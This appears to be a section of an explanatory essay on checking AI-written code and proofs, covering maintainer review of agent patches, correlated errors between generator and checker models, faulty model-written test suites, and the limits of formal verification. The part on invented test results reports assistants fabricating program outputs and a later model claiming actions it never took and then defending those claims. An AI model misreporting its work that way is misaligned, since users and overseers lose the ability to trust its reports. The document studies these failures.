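Much of the evidence on tests comes from coding agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair problems, a patch succeeds if it passes the project's tests. METR (2026) asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches, according to The Decoder. Even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. LeadDev puts the share between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

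Newer agents may do better, and these agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, which a human contributor would have had. A rejected patch may still work, since a maintainer can reject code for being hard to read.

Maintainers also accept changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured the effect of 30 fixes for slow code that agents had written and maintainers had accepted. Eighteen met the study's criterion for a real improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower. In 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix had worked. Across all the agents' fixes, including those that maintainers rejected, only one in nine came with a test of speed. Running each new test on the old code is an easy way to find tests that can't show whether a change worked.

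The share of agents' fixes that real projects accept is also a poor guide to quality because fixes can go unaccepted for reasons other than their flaws. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 cases and found that 17.3% of the proposed fixes had gone inactive and another 5.9% had been passed over for a different change. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may also reject a correct solution that works differently.

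### When the checker shares the generator's errors

Developers often have a second model review what the first one wrote. How much this helps depends on which faults the reviewer misses. Suppose the first model gets 10% of its programs wrong, and the reviewer missed 10% of faulty programs when it was tested on code from other sources. If it also misses 10% of the first model's faulty programs, 1% of all the programs will be both faulty and accepted. But if it misses 60% of them, because both models tend to misread requests in the same way, the figure is 6%, and the test on other code would not have revealed the problem.

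In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B write test suites for programming problems and kept the suites that accepted a known correct solution. These suites wrongly rejected 1.0% of the correct programs written by Qwen2.5 models, but 6.4% of those written by three other families of models. The suites evidently require some habits that the Qwen models share. The study measured shared style rather than shared faults, but shared assumptions could also cause faults to go undetected. If the model that writes a program and the model that tests it both assume that a list is never empty, the program could mishandle an empty list and the tests could miss the error.

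A model from another company may not provide an independent check, since the results of *The Counterfeit Conundrum* and *TIGER* suggest that different models often share blind spots and preferences. An interpreter is more independent because it runs the code as written, regardless of what the code was meant to do.

### Acceptance tests written by a model

An interpreter can show what a program returns, but somebody has to decide which results are acceptable. Models increasingly write the criteria for acceptable results, as test suites, answer keys or marking schemes. The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues examined how well they do this.

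The first experiment used a task where the right answer is never in doubt. A model received 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either listed all the words that fit or judged them one at a time. On 240 of these tasks, Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.77 for judging but only 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. Yet the three smaller models could state the rule almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.98 when they wrote it as a Python function instead.

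For programs, the researchers used 164 HumanEval problems and a pool of 1,560 correct and 904 wrong solutions, which they had sorted with a much larger set of tests. Each model wrote a test suite from the problem description alone. These are the shares of correct programs that the suites accepted:

| Author of the tests | Reasoning | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 19% |
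| Qwen2.5-72B | none | 42% |
| GPT-5.1 | off | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | low effort | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | off | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | low effort | 79% |

The GPT and Claude figures come from 80 of the problems. Reasoning clearly helped Opus, but the drop for GPT-5.1 could be due to chance. Newer models, or the same models with more reasoning, might write better tests.

The Qwen models' suites also rejected 94% to 98% of the wrong programs, but so would a suite that rejects nearly every program, right or wrong. The most common fault was a wrong expected output. Of 164 suites that Qwen2.5-14B wrote in one experiment, 70% ran properly but rejected the reference solution because the model had miscalculated what a correct program should return. Replacing the wrong values with the reference solution's real outputs raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and those suites caught about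 95% of wrong programs. So the model was good at choosing inputs that expose errors but bad at working out the correct outputs, a weakness also seen in tests of output prediction.

All the suites that still failed demanded an error on some input that the problem description never mentioned.

Missing entries in an answer key are especially hard to notice. In one experiment, models had to correct lists of synonyms in which wrong words had been added or right ones deleted. Qwen2.5-14B removed 86% of the wrong words but restored only 15% of the deleted ones. On lists of words that fit a rule, GPT-5.1 caught 94% of wrong entries and 64% of missing ones, but it also proposed removals for 64% of the lists that had no mistakes and additions for 54%. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, and the second figure is not clearly different from zero. A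 reviewer, human or model, can question a word that is on the list but has to think of a missing word before noticing its absence.

The pattern also appeared in a system that produced 43,227 school test questions. Among its faulty answer keys, 316 left out a right answer and 33 included a wrong one. This is weak evidence, because when the researchers reran the evaluator that diagnosed the faults, it gave the same failing verdict on such questions only 25% of the time.

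An acceptance test that omits an acceptable answer rejects good artifacts, and an agent that relies on it may "repair" a program that was already right. A test can also accept bad artifacts because it omits a condition of use. The study mostly concerns the first problem but has some evidence on the second. The Qwen suites that accepted the reference solution still accepted 8% to 17% of wrong programs.

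Discarding every test suite that rejects a known correct program cut the rate of wrongful rejections by the Qwen models' suites from between 58% and 81% to about 5% or less, though only 20% to 39% of the suites remained. This filter requires a correct program, which someone who asks a model for software often doesn't have.

### Test results that a model invented

A test is evidence only if somebody ran it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a free chat service based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The service had no interpreter, web access or file uploads. Of 11,429 conversations about Python, 450 contained a request that assumed an ability the service lacked, such as running code.

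The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations. In others it gave a qualified answer or made up a result as if it had done what the user asked. Among the most common kinds of request, it refused least often when a result was easiest to make up. The output of a short program is easy to make up, so a model asked to run `common` on [6, 8, 1] could reply with a sorted list, and the user would take this as a successful test.

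Those models are old, and current coding agents can run programs, but access to tools doesn't remove the problem by itself. O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report which found that o3, a later OpenAI model, often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't taken, then defended those claims when users challenged them. A log written by the interpreter is therefore much better evidence that the tests passed than a model's statement that they did.

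### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A proof can cover every input, including those nobody would think to try. In the strongest example of AI-written software proofs, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, a collaboration with the company Theorem.

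The project began with existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how these became proofs. Anthropic expressed the outcome each test expects as a mathematical property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of that property, and the kernel of Rocq, a long-established proof system, checked it. For each of 239 test programs, the theorem has roughly this form:

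for every input x smaller than 64 MB, run(P, x) ends in a normal exit

Here P is the compiled program, and "run" is a mathematical description of how a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system would execute it. A normal exit means that the program doesn't crash, fail one of its own assertions or cause a memory-safety error, such as writing outside the space reserved for its data. Attackers often exploit memory-safety errors. The theorem covers more inputs than anyone could test.

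According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude also used the proofs to find hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and it prepared fixes for them. One was a flaw in the libexpat library that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

But the theorem doesn't show that the library's answers are right, except where a test program contains an assertion about them. A theorem of this kind would be true of `common`, for example, because `common` always exits normally when its inputs are lists of whole numbers. The theorem also doesn't cover parts of the library that the test program never reaches, programs that run several threads at once, code loaded from shared libraries, or faulty hardware. And it applies to one compiled program, so a copy compiled for an ordinary PC would need its own proof. *Announcing Zellic's and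 V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a whole program on x86 processors, which are much more common in practice but harder to model.

The work took a few weeks, whereas experts spent years on seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, according to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026). The two efforts aren't directly comparable, because the seL4 proof establishes much more, namely that the code does exactly what its specification requires.

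### Proving the wrong thing

The generator's reliability matters much less when a proof checker is used. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model can try again. He would prefer AI-written code with a proof to code written by hand. This seems right about the proof itself, but the checker doesn't check whether the theorem expresses what the code is supposed to do, or whether the mathematical model matches the real program.

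Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that was asked to formalise the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The model wrote a theorem in which x had to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. They also cite an agent whose formal statements were accepted by the proof system 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original mathematics only 60.5% of the time. In another study they cite, language models that judged AI-written specifications missed a quarter of the failures. A model that writes the program, the specification and the proof could therefore misinterpret the request and still produce a valid proof that the program meets the mistaken specification.

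Anthropic's project avoided much of this risk because existing tests determined what Claude had to prove. The project also worked on compiled code, so nobody had to trust a compiler. But in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that the trusted part is still huge because it includes the descriptions of the processor and of Linux. He thinks people should name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

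Errors do occur in the trusted part. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, with random inputs. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. The proof had not covered the runtime, which is the supporting code the program needs to run.

Proofs and tests therefore work well together. In another part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of the language. OpenNET reports that the researchers then compared it with the standard interpreter on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences, roughly 850 at that rate, were known edge cases. This comparison tested whether the formal description matched real Python, which the proof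 could not do.

Many artifacts have no exact description to prove anything about. A proof might establish that a game always ends, but not that people will enjoy it. Proof is even harder in biology. *Formal Verification is Overrated* considers a proposal to require proof that synthetic DNA is safe for humans, and argues that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

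### Does the generator need to understand?

Arguably, none of this requires the generator to understand anything. Steam engines worked for about a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of them in 1824. In 2006, NASA flew antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the ones that score best. The algorithm had no theory of radio waves, so engineers relied on simulations and measurements of the finished antennas. Many of the protein binders in the previous sections also worked, although the structure predictors behind them often don't account for chemistry.

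A statistical argument also supports this view. If an artifact passes all of 3,000 independent trials drawn at random from its real conditions of use, that is good evidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%, by the same calculation as for rare game rules. This holds whether the designer was an expert, a language model or a random process.

However, a designer's understanding still affects how many faults reach the check.
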